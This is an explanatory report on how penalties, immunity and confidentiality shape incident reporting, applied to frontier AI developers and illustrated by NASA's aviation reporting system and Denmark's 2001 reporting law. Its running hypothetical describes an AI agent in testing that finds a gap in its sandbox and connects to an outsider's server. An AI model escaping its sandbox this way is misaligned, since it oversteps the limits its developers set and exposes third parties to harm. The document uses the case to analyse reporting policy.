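# Penalties and Honest Disclosure in AI Safety Reporting

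## How penalties change what a company reports

Incident reporting is the practice in which companies in a hazardous industry tell a regulator, and sometimes the public, about accidents, close calls and worrying test results. Airlines and chemical manufacturers have done it for decades. Reporting laws began to cover AI companies only recently, and they mostly apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several of these laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

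Regulators need safety reports because a company knows far more about its own systems than an inspector can learn from outside. But the regulator that reads a report can usually also fine the company that sent it, and the report may be the best evidence against that company. Companies have a reason to stop reporting if every report leads to a fine, but if no report ever does, they can keep reporting without changing what they do.

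Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that runs programs and uses tools by itself, inside a sandbox (a computer environment sealed off from the internet). The agent finds a gap in the sandbox and connects to someone else's server. It explores the server but changes nothing. An engineer notices the connection in the logs the next morning, and nobody outside the company knows about it.

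The agent crossed a limit it was meant to respect, so the event is an *incident*, the term for any event in which an AI system, aircraft or product caused harm or crossed such a limit. It is also a *near-miss*, because the agent did no damage but easily could have. In a variation of this story, the engineer learns from a test that the model can break out of this kind of sandbox whenever someone asks it to, but it has not yet done so outside the company's control. The company then has a *dangerous finding*, a test result showing that a system could cause serious harm, although nothing has yet gone wrong. A law that covers only incidents does not cover dangerous findings.

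A regulator that wants companies to report incidents can offer several kinds of protection. Under a *just culture*, an engineer who misconfigures a sandbox by honest mistake is not punished, but one who knowingly switches off a network filter to save time, or who is grossly negligent, is still held accountable. A *safe harbor* is a legal promise that those who meet stated conditions, such as reporting within a few days, escape some or all sanctions. A *use restriction* offers less protection, keeping the report itself out of enforcement and lawsuits but letting the regulator use the same facts if it learns them another way, such as from a server owner's logs.

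Other protections concern the sender's name. The recipient of a *confidential report* knows who sent it and keeps the name secret, as NASA does for American pilots. An *anonymous report* has no name on it, so nobody can call the sender with a question. *De-identification* means removing names and other identifying details before the recipient shares a report more widely.

The *underlying penalty* is the sanction for the event or violation itself, here the escape from the sandbox. The *concealment penalty* is the extra sanction for failing to report, reporting late or reporting falsely. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) cites hit-and-run statutes, which generally make it a crime not to report an accident. It also cites the American law on releases of hazardous substances, under which a company that fails to report a spill risks fines or prison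 terms on top of any penalty for the spill.

### Ways of staying silent

A company can usually stay silent about a problem without lying. An engineer might tell a manager about a harmless connection, and the manager might decide it is not worth a regulator's time, so nobody reports it. The company might also avoid finding problems by keeping its logs for a day instead of a year, or by skipping a test that could turn up something awkward. Or people might look into a problem but write nothing down, so that there is no record for a court to demand later.

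A company can also have outside counsel commission an inquiry, then argue that the findings fall under attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer out of court. Some American states created a similar privilege for companies that audit their own environmental record. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, counted at least 18 such states by the end of 1996 and concluded that the privileges did not give companies proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

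If the statute's threshold for reporting is a "serious" incident, someone who works for the company usually has to decide whether a connection that damaged nothing was serious.

A penalty for concealment applies to a manager who knew about a problem and said nothing. It may not apply to a company that read the reporting threshold narrowly, because that reading was at least arguable, and it does not apply to a company that never looked for problems, because that company had nothing to conceal. A harsh penalty can therefore lead a company that would have hidden problems to avoid looking for them instead. This is worse, because then even the company does not know about problems such as a gap in its sandbox.

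### When reporting pays

Let F be the underlying penalty and D the company's other losses from disclosure, such as a delayed product, lawsuits, and a damaged reputation. Let N be the penalty for concealment and p the chance that someone discovers an event the company concealed. Assume for now that F and D are the same whether the company reports the event or someone else discovers it.

A company that reports pays F + D for certain. A company that stays silent pays nothing if its luck holds, and F + D + N if it does not. If it cares only about money, it reports when

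F + D < p(F + D + N),

which rearranges to

N > (F + D)(1 − p)/p.

Here are some values in millions of dollars. They are invented for the example and are not the fines in any current AI law.

| Case | F | D | p | N must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 45 |
| Underlying penalty doubled | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 54 |
| Underlying penalty abolished for everyone | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 36 |
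| Underlying penalty waived only for those who report | 0 if reported, 1 if discovered | 4 | 0.1 | 35 |
| Discovery made more likely | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 |

If a concealed incident has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, every million added to the fine for an incident adds nine million to the concealment penalty needed to make companies report honestly. A legislature that doubles the fine for sandbox escapes and changes nothing else therefore makes concealing them more attractive.

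Immunity has a limited effect because it removes only the fine, F, which in this example is one fifth of the company's loss from reporting. The company still faces D, the harm from delay, lawsuits and bad press, so the threshold for N falls only from 45 to 36, or to 35 if the waiver is limited to those who report. Reducing D can help more. If confidentiality and a use restriction lowered D from 4 to 1 while the fine stayed in place, N would have to exceed only 18. But a government may be able to remove only part of D, since it can keep a report out of court but can't make customers forget a story that got out.

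Raising the probability of detection, p, does the most to deter concealment. At p = 0.5, a concealment penalty a little above 5 million is enough, and even a modest increase in p from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 45 million to 20 million. Inspectors can raise p, as can employees who talk and the owner of the server, if he reads his logs.

It is too simple to assume that a company loses the same amount whether it discloses a problem or is found out. Customers and newspapers tend to treat a cover-up more harshly than a confession, and the extra loss acts as part of N even though no court imposed it. Delay, however, weakens the incentive to disclose, because if the problem is discovered five years later, the managers who chose silence may have left with their bonuses.

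The inequality also treats the decision as a single event. A frontier developer will deal with the same regulator repeatedly, and a reputation for candor may be worth more to it than avoiding one fine. The regulator is in a similar position, because other companies will see if it harshly punishes one that reported.

The classical theory of deterrence leaves out conscience. According to *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022), it assumes that people pursue their narrow self-interest, respond to criminal law only because of the threat of public sanctions, and weigh all expected costs and benefits before they act. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Battle for our Souls*, replace these assumptions with findings from psychology, including that people care about others, decide mostly by intuition, and respond to the condemnation a law expresses as well as to the sanction. Some engineers will therefore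 report even when it is against their own interest, but it would be unwise to build a regime that depends on them.

Finally, "the company" in the inequality is many people with different interests. The engineer who saw the log entry does not pay the fine, but she may lose her job for reporting it. Her manager's bonus may depend on the launch date. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) find that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether the authorities target the corporation or the managers themselves.

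### Why punish the event at all

Even if the underlying penalty discourages reports, abolishing it and punishing only concealment would remove a reason to avoid causing harm. The standard argument for keeping it goes back to a model of crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, which Kaplow and Shavell take as their starting point. In the model, someone who gains b from a harmful act and faces a sanction s with probability p commits the act whenever b is at least ps. With no sanction, everyone who gains anything from the act commits it. If the state catches one offender in ten, the sanction for a harm of 10 million has to be 100 million to make people take account of that harm. In the sandbox case, the underlying penalty is part of the developer's financial reason to build a better sandbox before the test.

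Becker added that catching offenders is expensive and fining them is cheap, so a state can save money by catching few of them and fining those few as much as they can pay. Followed literally, this advice would badly undermine reporting, because a company that is unlikely to be caught has good reason to stay silent.

Kaplow and Shavell found a way to get offenders to report without weakening deterrence. Those who report pay a smaller sanction r, equal to or slightly less than ps, the probability of being caught times the full sanction. In the example, they pay 10 million instead of facing a one-in-ten risk of 100 million. Offenders are then no worse off reporting than staying silent, so they report. Nobody who was deterred before has a new reason to offend, because the average penalty is about the same. The state also saves on inspections. If it inspects a tenth of a thousand companies, it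 makes 100 inspections. If 200 of those companies offend and report it, the state can inspect a tenth of the other 800, which takes only 80 inspections. People who dislike risk also benefit, because a known payment replaces a gamble.

The discount this requires is s(1 − p), where s is the full sanction and p is the chance of detection. That is 90 percent of the full sanction when the chance of detection is one in ten, and half when the chance is even. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual reductions were often modest even where punishment was far from certain, and they named this as one reason why people who ought to confess do not. Some people also underestimate the sanction or the risk of getting caught, some do not realize they committed an offense, and some know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely.

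Extending the model to acts of differing severity gives a less obvious result. The state should most often inspect those who report that nothing happened. It should inspect the rest less often the more serious the act they admit to, and should not inspect those who admit to the worst acts. A regulator that inspects companies because they recently reported an incident does the opposite.

The model omits D, however, and D may be most of the total cost for an AI developer. If D is included and there is no concealment penalty, a company will report only if the sanction for doing so is below pF − (1 − p)D. With F = 1 million, D = 4 million and p = 0.1, that limit is minus 3.5 million, so the state would have to pay the company more than 3.5 million to report. Governments seldom do this, so the incentive to report has to come from the concealment penalty.

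A large penalty for concealment can punish innocent companies, as Kaplow and Shavell show when they allow inspectors to make mistakes. In their scheme, all the guilty confess, so everyone punished for concealment is innocent and was wrongly accused by an inspector. Real regimes never get every offender to confess, so their concealment penalties fall on guilty companies too. But anyone proposing a penalty of 45 million for an unreported near-miss should expect it to sometimes fall on companies that honestly thought they had nothing to report.

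The discount can also be too large. Admati and colleagues find that when deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, reducing penalties for corporations that report themselves can increase total harm by making the misconduct more profitable. This is compatible with Kaplow and Shavell, who reduce the penalty only to the expected sanction. In the example above, charging the reporting company 2 million instead of 10 million would make the harmful act cheaper than it is with no discount. The right figure is hard to set in practice because it depends on p, and no regulator knows how many incidents it has missed.

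### Companies that police their own staff

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines cases where a company and its employees want different things. Under the traditional American rule, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to prevent them and reported them itself. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) restates the problem with this rule, which is that a company that helps catch an employee becomes more likely to be held liable itself.

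A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose employees commit ten violations a year, outsiders catch one in ten, and the company is fined 5 million for each one caught. Its expected fines are 5 million a year. If it sets up a good monitoring program that deters four of the ten violations and exposes half of the remaining six, it has fewer violations, but its expected fines rise to 15 million. Doubling the fine widens the gap, to 30 million with the program and 10 million without it. For the program to save the company money, the fine for a company that monitors and reports would have to fall by more than two thirds, and further still to cover the cost of the program.

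Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which a company can take to make misconduct harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make it more likely that someone detects and punishes it. Strict liability works reasonably well for prevention but badly for policing. By the same reasoning, a fine for every sandbox escape gives the developer good reason to strengthen the sandbox's walls but little reason to keep detailed logs of what happens there.

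Their remedy combines high penalties with large reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report, but the reductions never eliminate the penalty. A company that did everything right would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that the price of its products reflects the damage its business does. Arlen gave another reason in 2013, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. If companies that report pay nothing, Arlen argued, they can set up pay schemes that encourage crime, report the crime and keep the profits. She also opposes letting a company off because it has a compliance program, since such programs are "all too easy to fake". *Deterring Corporate Crime* likewise rejects exemptions based solely on a program that looks effective.

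The United States tried something close to this in 1991, when new sentencing guidelines reduced fines for companies that had effective compliance programs, reported themselves or cooperated. Arlen argues that the reductions were too small to outweigh the added risk of getting caught, and that they were smallest in percentage terms for large firms whose managers were involved, where the government most needed help. Crimes at publicly held firms went on for as long after the guidelines as before, which is consistent with her argument but doesn't prove it. She also notes that on average only one convicted firm a year had reported itself, but this figure is harder to interpret because prosecutors increasingly declined to charge companies that came forward. Arlen told Corporate Crime Reporter that evidence of deterrence is very hard to find, since nobody can count the crimes that stay hidden.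 She also said that outside counsel often advise companies not to report when the government is unlikely to find out.

### Testing under a duty to disclose

The developer facing a concealment penalty above 45 million will report whatever it knows, and reporting costs it 5 million. If it had never checked its logs, it would have faced a one-in-ten chance of losing the same 5 million, or half a million on average, assuming the law does not punish ignorance. Not knowing therefore saves it 4.5 million on average, minus whatever it could have saved by fixing the problem early.

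*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes this effect for companies that sell products of unknown risk. Each company can pay for a test that reveals the risk. It must publish the result if disclosure is mandatory but can withhold it if disclosure is voluntary. When a company stays silent under the voluntary rule, buyers cannot tell whether it got a bad result or never tested.

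This example uses their formula for companies facing a straight-line demand curve. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be low or high. A company earns 16 million if buyers know the risk is low, 4 million if they know it is high and 9 million if nobody knows. Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests earns 10 million on average, so the test is worth 1 million more than not testing. Under voluntary disclosure, suppose half of all companies test. Buyers grow a little suspicious of silence, and a silent company earns about 7.1 million. A company that tests earns 16 million if the news is good and 7.1 million if it is bad, because it can keep bad news to itself. It averages about 11.6 million, so the test is worth roughly 4.4 million. A company would therefore run a test that costs 3 million if disclosure is voluntary, but not if it is mandatory.

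In this setting, companies with bad results can stay silent because buyers cannot tell them apart from companies that do not know their risk. The usual objection is that buyers should assume the worst of any company that says nothing, so all but the riskiest would disclose. Polinsky and Shavell answer that buyers can draw that conclusion only if everyone knows that every company has tested.

For any given amount of testing, mandatory disclosure is better than voluntary disclosure because buyers learn the bad news too. But companies test less when they must disclose the results. Whether the gain outweighs the lost tests depends on the numbers, and the paper gives no simple rule for telling when it does. The same tradeoff exists under a negligence rule, where companies that take proper care owe nothing. It disappears under strict liability, because buyers who know they will be fully compensated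 don't need to know the risk.

Parts of this model do not fit AI well. The owner of the server in the example bought nothing from the developer, so buyers' reactions are at most one of the developer's concerns, and delay and lawsuits may matter more. The model also leaves out an important reason to test, which is to fix the problems the test finds. A developer that wants an agent it can sell has that reason whatever the disclosure law says. But the model's central point, that a test is worth less to a company that cannot keep a bad result private, does not depend on buyers or prices.

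Polinsky and Shavell write that if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should clearly require disclosure as well. A duty to report dangerous findings therefore works best alongside a duty to look for them, but someone has to specify what to look for. The American product rules they cite leave gaps. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but need not find out whether the smoke is toxic.

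## The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets people who work in American aviation report hazards and their own mistakes. They send their reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses. Reporting is voluntary, so there is no penalty for concealment, yet ASRS gets about 100,000 reports a year.

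### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong wind. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 nautical miles out. The captain took this to mean he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the runway. During the descent he noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on his chart, discussed it with the crew, and decided that the clearance allowed him to continue. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

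The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes. Its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) found that the probable cause of a crash was the crew's decision to descend, which they made because air traffic control procedures were unclear.

Another crew, flying for United Airlines, had made the same mistake at the same airport in October, according to a NASA paper, *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. They landed safely, reviewed the approach afterwards, and realized that they had been at 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out. They reported the mistake through a safety program that United had started that January. Pilots could report without giving their names, and United had promised not to punish anyone for what they reported.

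United followed up on the report by contacting the Dulles tower. Its representative understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles from the airport and would watch the flights on radar unless they were busy. The airline also went over the approach with several of its other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice reminding them to check the minimum altitudes before descending, but nobody sent the notice to TWA.

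A promise not to punish had produced an honest report, but it did not reach the people who needed it. United had one near-miss and a handful of pilots who read the chart properly, so the event looked like one crew's mistake. A similar report from a second airline might have suggested that the procedures were at fault, but nobody was collecting reports from both airlines.

The FAA had reason to act even without the lost warning. In December 1970, it told its controllers in an internal notice that pilots and controllers seemed to misunderstand the altitudes in approach clearances. It cancelled the notice six months later. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion, despite knowing about it for years, as a contributing factor in the crash. Better reporting would have helped only if someone had acted on the reports.

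Witnesses also told the investigators that people had hidden unsafe conditions from both the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment. They recommended a reporting system with immunity for those who used it.

### From the FAA to NASA

The FAA set up such a program itself in the spring of 1975. It offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported promptly, except in cases of crime, accident, recklessness, willful misconduct or gross negligence, and it promised not to use their reports against them. William Reynard, who later directed ASRS, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the problem was that people in aviation had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules.

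The FAA asked NASA to take over collecting the reports. NASA did research and had no power to punish pilots, so both pilots and the FAA could accept it as a go-between. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA still pays for most of it. Since the FAA had already offered immunity, the main change was that NASA received the reports instead of the FAA.

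NASA received 1,464 reports in the reporting system's first quarter of operation, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. NASA sent 130 alert bulletins about possible hazards, and the FAA and others replied to 108 of them.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a first officer misunderstands a clearance and flies 1,000 feet too low before she notices and climbs back. No other aircraft is nearby. That evening she fills in an ASRS form, online or on paper. The identification strip at the top has her name and contact details, and the rest of the form has her account.

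NASA stamps each report with the date and time. Two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and decide how to handle it. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name still on it. They send accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, also with the reporter's name. If an analyst sees an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA sends an alert without the reporter's name to whoever can fix it.

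An analyst may then call her, perhaps to ask why she misunderstood the clearance. Analysts are not allowed to contact anyone else to check her story, so the system records her version of events. If the captain also filed a report, analysts combine the two into one record.

Once the analysts need nothing more from the reporter, NASA removes the identification strip from her report and returns it to her as proof that she reported. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so the confidential report becomes anonymous, and NASA could not identify her later even if asked.

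The analysts also delete the names of other people and companies and code the event by type. They record what went wrong and what prevented an accident, which in this case was that she noticed the problem. After a final check, her account enters a public database and NASA destroys the original. But according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20 percent of submitted reports enter the database, though NASA keeps a broad classification of all of them.

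The staff are mainly retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let its analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

Reynard thought people would stop reporting if they saw no results. In the 1990s the first officer would have received her strip within days, along with a thank-you letter, two blank forms and the latest issue of *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter of lessons from other people's reports.

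### Three separate protections

Accounts of ASRS often say it offers "immunity", a word that covers three different promises. The FAA's advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) contains the most recent version of the terms.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for any information that might identify the people in a report, and NASA promises not to release it. According to the FAA, nobody has breached this confidentiality since NASA took over the reporting system.

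In 1979 the FAA put the use restriction into a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, headed *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. The FAA may not use ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. It therefore may not use a report as a lead to find other evidence. But if a controller saw the plane descend on radar and reported it, the FAA can open a case on the controller's evidence.

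The waiver of sanction is for that situation. The FAA treats a report to NASA as a sign of "a constructive attitude". It may still find that the first officer violated a rule, and the finding stands, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence that led to action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709.
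- No FAA enforcement action has found her in violation of the aviation statute or the FAA's regulations in the five years before the event.
- She proves that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

The second part of the deadline is fairly recent. Pilots often first learned of a problem when an inspector called several weeks after the flight, too late to meet the 10-day limit. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, many FAA officials gave those pilots the waiver anyway if they reported promptly after the call, and the previous version of the circular made this official.

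The conditions also make the waiver hard to use repeatedly. The finding stands even when the penalty is waived, so by the wording of the third condition it rules out another waiver for the next five years. She can still file as many reports as she likes and keep the other two protections.

The table shows how the promises apply to different reports.

| What she reports | NASA keeps her name secret | FAA may not use the report | FAA waives the penalty if it learns of the event elsewhere |
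|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation, within 10 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inadvertent violation, a month after she noticed it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inadvertent violation, with an earlier one on record from three years ago | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accident or crime | No | No | No |

A pilot who knowingly broke a rule can therefore safely report it to NASA, but gets no protection if the FAA finds out some other way. This distinction between honest mistakes and deliberate violations resembles just culture, which European law later defined formally. Air traffic controllers covered by a separate reporting program get their protection from penalties through that program.

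The waiver also has a weaker legal basis than the use restriction. It appears only in the circular, where the FAA notes that the contents do not have the force of law.

### Why people report without a concealment penalty

Suppose a suspension would cost the first officer $20,000 in lost pay, and the FAA has a one-in-ten chance of learning about her descent from someone else. (Both figures are invented.) If she stays silent, her expected loss is $2,000. If she reports, the FAA is just as likely to find out, but it will not suspend her if it does. Reporting takes her half an hour and saves her $2,000 on average.

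A company that reports itself to its regulator is certain to be penalized, so it needs an incentive to report, either a smaller penalty for disclosure or an extra penalty for concealment. ASRS works without either, because the FAA never receives the name of a first officer who files a report.

It is less clear how much the waiver adds. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without one, but that the use restriction was essential. The aviation community had not specifically asked for a waiver, and in 1979, after an argument over whether it should exist, the FAA narrowed it. Reynard believed the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the program. However, pilots often file to get the waiver, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. The number of reports kept growing after 1979, so the narrower waiver was evidently enough, but nobody has tried running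 ASRS without one.

Waiving the sanction removes some of the incentive to fly carefully. Under Kaplow and Shavell's proposal, self-reporters would still face the sanction's expected value, $2,000 in this example, while the FAA reduces it to zero. This probably matters less for pilots than for most offenders, because careless flying also endangers the pilot.

### Workers and companies

ASRS protects individual workers who file reports, not companies. NASA has separate forms for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. An airline that wants leniency for its own violations uses a different FAA program.

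The system works partly because the first officer does not need her employer's permission to write to NASA, so no manager can decide, as United did in 1974, that an event needs to go no further. The NASA paper on confidential reporting warns that organizations running their own systems may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad or puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Many airlines now run their own reporting programs with the FAA, and some send copies of the reports to NASA.

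De-identification is also easier for individuals than for companies. NASA received about 408 reports per working day in 2023, so a first officer who descended too low is hard to identify once NASA removes names and flight numbers. In an industry with only a few companies, a description of the product alone might reveal which company sent the report.

Compared with a company, a worker also faces fewer losses that the government cannot waive. If nobody learns her name, she faces no delayed product, fall in share price or customer lawsuit. When an AI agent escapes from its sandbox, the engineer who read the logs is in the worker's position. Several proposals for AI incident reporting copy ASRS. Copying it exactly would protect that engineer but give the developer no reason to report.

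### Reports, alerts and repairs

ASRS reports, most of them from pilots, rose from about 3,000 a year at first to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 in total. Annual reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, then rose to 106,087 in 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* relays the agency's view that the increase since 2020 was a good sign, but much of it was probably just a return to normal flying.

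NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023. Between 2014 and 2023 the most common subject was the condition of airport facilities, with 389 alerts, followed by aircraft systems with 295. NASA cannot order a fix, so the response depends on who receives the alert.

The examples of success that NASA chose from 2023 are small and practical. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X on a piece of closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for a usable taxiway. Another report led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed a holding pattern in different directions, and it arranged to correct them. A pilot who noticed either problem would have had little reason to hide it or to write to a regulator about it.

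NASA issued about one alert for every 11 reports in the reporting system's first quarter, but only about one for every 600 between 2014 and 2023. The decline could mean that the worst hazards are gone, that many people now file routine reports to get the waiver, or that analysts are more selective, but the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

The National Academy of Public Administration, an outside body that studies how government agencies are run, published a favorable review of the program in 1994, and the president of the Flight Safety Foundation served on its advisory panel.

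### Why the reports cannot measure how often errors happen

The number of reports depends on how many errors people make and what share of those errors they report. Suppose pilots descend too low 10,000 times in one year and report 1,000 of them. The next year they do it 8,000 times, but a publicity campaign gets them to report 1,200. Reports have risen by 20 percent while errors have fallen by 20 percent, and an analyst who sees only the reports would conclude that flying had become more dangerous.

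The share of errors reported also varies by type of error. The waiver is most useful to a pilot who suspects a controller saw the mistake, so errors visible on radar are likely to be reported more often than errors only the crew know about. The NASA paper on confidential reporting acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, "although they are sometimes treated as such".

Analysts choose which reports go into the public database, which adds a second round of selection. NASA's *CALLBACK* describes the database as the place for the "most engaging, pertinent reports". Researchers can therefore use it to study how crews misread charts, but not to estimate how often they do.

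The reports can establish a minimum count. If 1,000 truthful reports describe separate descents, there were at least 1,000 descents, which is sometimes enough to show that a procedure needs fixing.

Measuring a trend requires asking a representative sample of pilots the same questions year after year. NASA tried to do this with a survey project called NAOMS. *Aviation Safety*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that NASA expected the surveys to become permanent and track the rates of events, but the project ended in January 2007 without meeting these goals.

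### What made flying safer

Flying in the United States became far safer in the decades after TWA 514, but ASRS was only one of several changes that followed the crash. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* lists the others. The FAA told airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when a plane gets too close to terrain, by December 1975. It clarified what pilots must do after a clearance like the one TWA 514 received, and required controllers to state altitude restrictions. It also modified its radar system to alert controllers when a plane strayed from its altitude. Later approach charts showed minimum altitudes more clearly.

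The FAA considers the warning systems the most significant of these changes. It credits them and their successors with helping to cut the rate of crashes in which a working plane flies into the ground from one in every 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million. On TWA 514, a simpler instrument gave the first alarm seven seconds before impact. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*, published for the fiftieth anniversary of the crash, the foundation's president calls terrain warning systems a key contributor to the dramatic decline in fatal accidents.

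Most of these changes came within a few years of each other, so comparing accident rates before and after 1976 cannot isolate the effect of ASRS. Their effects also overlap, since a cockpit alarm can prevent the same crash as a report about a bad chart. Reynard thought it reasonable to say that ASRS had prevented accidents and saved lives, but he conceded that nobody can document an accident that did not happen.

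## Denmark's reporting law and European just culture

Denmark changed its aviation reporting law in August 2001, and Danish officials published counts of reports from before and after. The counts give a rough idea of how much more people report once the law protects them, which the American figures can't show.

Before the reform, Danish air traffic controllers often did not report losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the required minimum distance. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* attributes their silence to fear of sanctions, particularly when the controller was partly or fully responsible. It draws on an article by the head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider.

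Pilots filed reports, but they had little protection when they admitted mistakes. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, journalists could get the reports on request, and pilots who had broken aviation law could be prosecuted.

In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association went on prime-time television and described the obstacles to reporting. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by GAIN, an international network of airlines, unions and regulators, credits the interview with interesting a parliamentary committee in the problem. The committee asked people in the industry to explain it, and parliament passed the new law in 2001.

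### What the law required and promised

The law gave pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports separate lists of events they had to report. The controllers' list included losses of separation, aircraft on a runway where they should not be, and radio or radar failures. Anyone who did not report a listed event could be fined.

In Denmark, an air traffic controller who lets two aircraft pass too close together is immune from criminal and disciplinary penalties for it if she reports it within 72 hours. (American pilots have ten days to qualify for their waiver.) The exceptions are accidents, deliberate sabotage, and negligence due to alcohol or drugs; SKYbrary also lists gross negligence. Her report goes into a locked compartment that only Naviair's incident investigators can open. The press cannot obtain it under the freedom of information act, and an official who leaks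 it commits an offense.

The pilots involved have to report the same event. Their account does not incriminate the controller if she has also reported it, but she has no immunity if she has said nothing. With invented figures, the sanction for the loss of separation might be 20,000 kroner and the fine for not reporting 10,000, and the chance of someone else reporting it might have risen from one in ten to one in two. Under the old rules, silence cost her 2,000 kroner on average and reporting cost her 20,000. Under the new ones, silence costs her 15,000 on average and reporting costs her nothing.

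The reform therefore shifted every term in this report's opening inequality in favor of reporting. It waived the underlying penalty, reduced the other losses from disclosure, added a concealment penalty, and made discovery more likely.

Danish controllers reported to their own employer and their regulator, not to an outside body like NASA. American pilots had distrusted that arrangement in 1975. At Naviair's briefings on the new system, controllers raised doubts about confidentiality and punishment, and the investigators explained what the law guaranteed. A legal guarantee, with penalties for officials who break it, may be a workable substitute for a neutral recipient.

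Accounts of the law differ on how strong the immunity was. SKYbrary describes it as the only Danish law that guarantees immunity from prosecution for an otherwise punishable offense. The Danish conference paper describes a weaker protection, under which prosecutors cannot base a case on a report.

A controller with immunity could still face consequences. Naviair's investigators could give her name to management if they found gross negligence, substance abuse or signs that she was no longer competent. Management could then retrain her, limit the positions she worked, or withdraw her certification. According to SKYbrary, these steps never had a disciplinary purpose, though a controller who lost her certification might have seen it as punishment.

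### How far reporting rose

GAIN gives the counts for controllers, and the Danish conference paper gives the change for pilots.

| Reports | Year before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from controllers | 15 | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation reported by controllers | 15 | 40–50 in the first year |
| Pilots' reports on flight operations | Not given | More than 75 percent higher over two years |

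The jump from 15 to 980 reports is a poor measure of the change because the two numbers count different things. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have been losses of separation, while the 980 also include minor deviations and equipment faults. According to the Danish paper, many of the controllers' reports described kinds of events they had not reported before. Losses of separation are the fairer comparison, and reports of those roughly tripled.

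Pilots had already been filing many more reports than controllers before the law. Denmark received 3,617 reports in 2002, and about 2,500 of them (69 percent) were pilots' reports on flight operations. If that was more than 75 percent above the old level, pilots had been filing up to about 1,400 a year without immunity. Fear of punishment had evidently deterred controllers far more than pilots, or else the airlines had been better at collecting reports.

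More traffic could hardly have tripled the reports of lost separation in one year, but the law was not the only change. Naviair wrote to every controller, held extensive briefings, introduced electronic forms, and set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists, who told people who filed reports what they had found. Controllers also met in groups twice a year to discuss reported events, with radar replays where possible. Any of these changes might have increased reporting even under the old law.

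In October 2001, two months after the law took effect, a Scandinavian Airlines jet bound for Copenhagen hit a business jet on a foggy runway in Milan, killing 118 people. Danish pilots and controllers would have had good reason to pay more attention to runway errors that winter even without the law.

Parliament introduced the duty to report, the immunity, the confidentiality and the fine together, so the report counts cannot show which of them mattered most. The duty alone would probably have had less effect, because reporting would still have led to a penalty.

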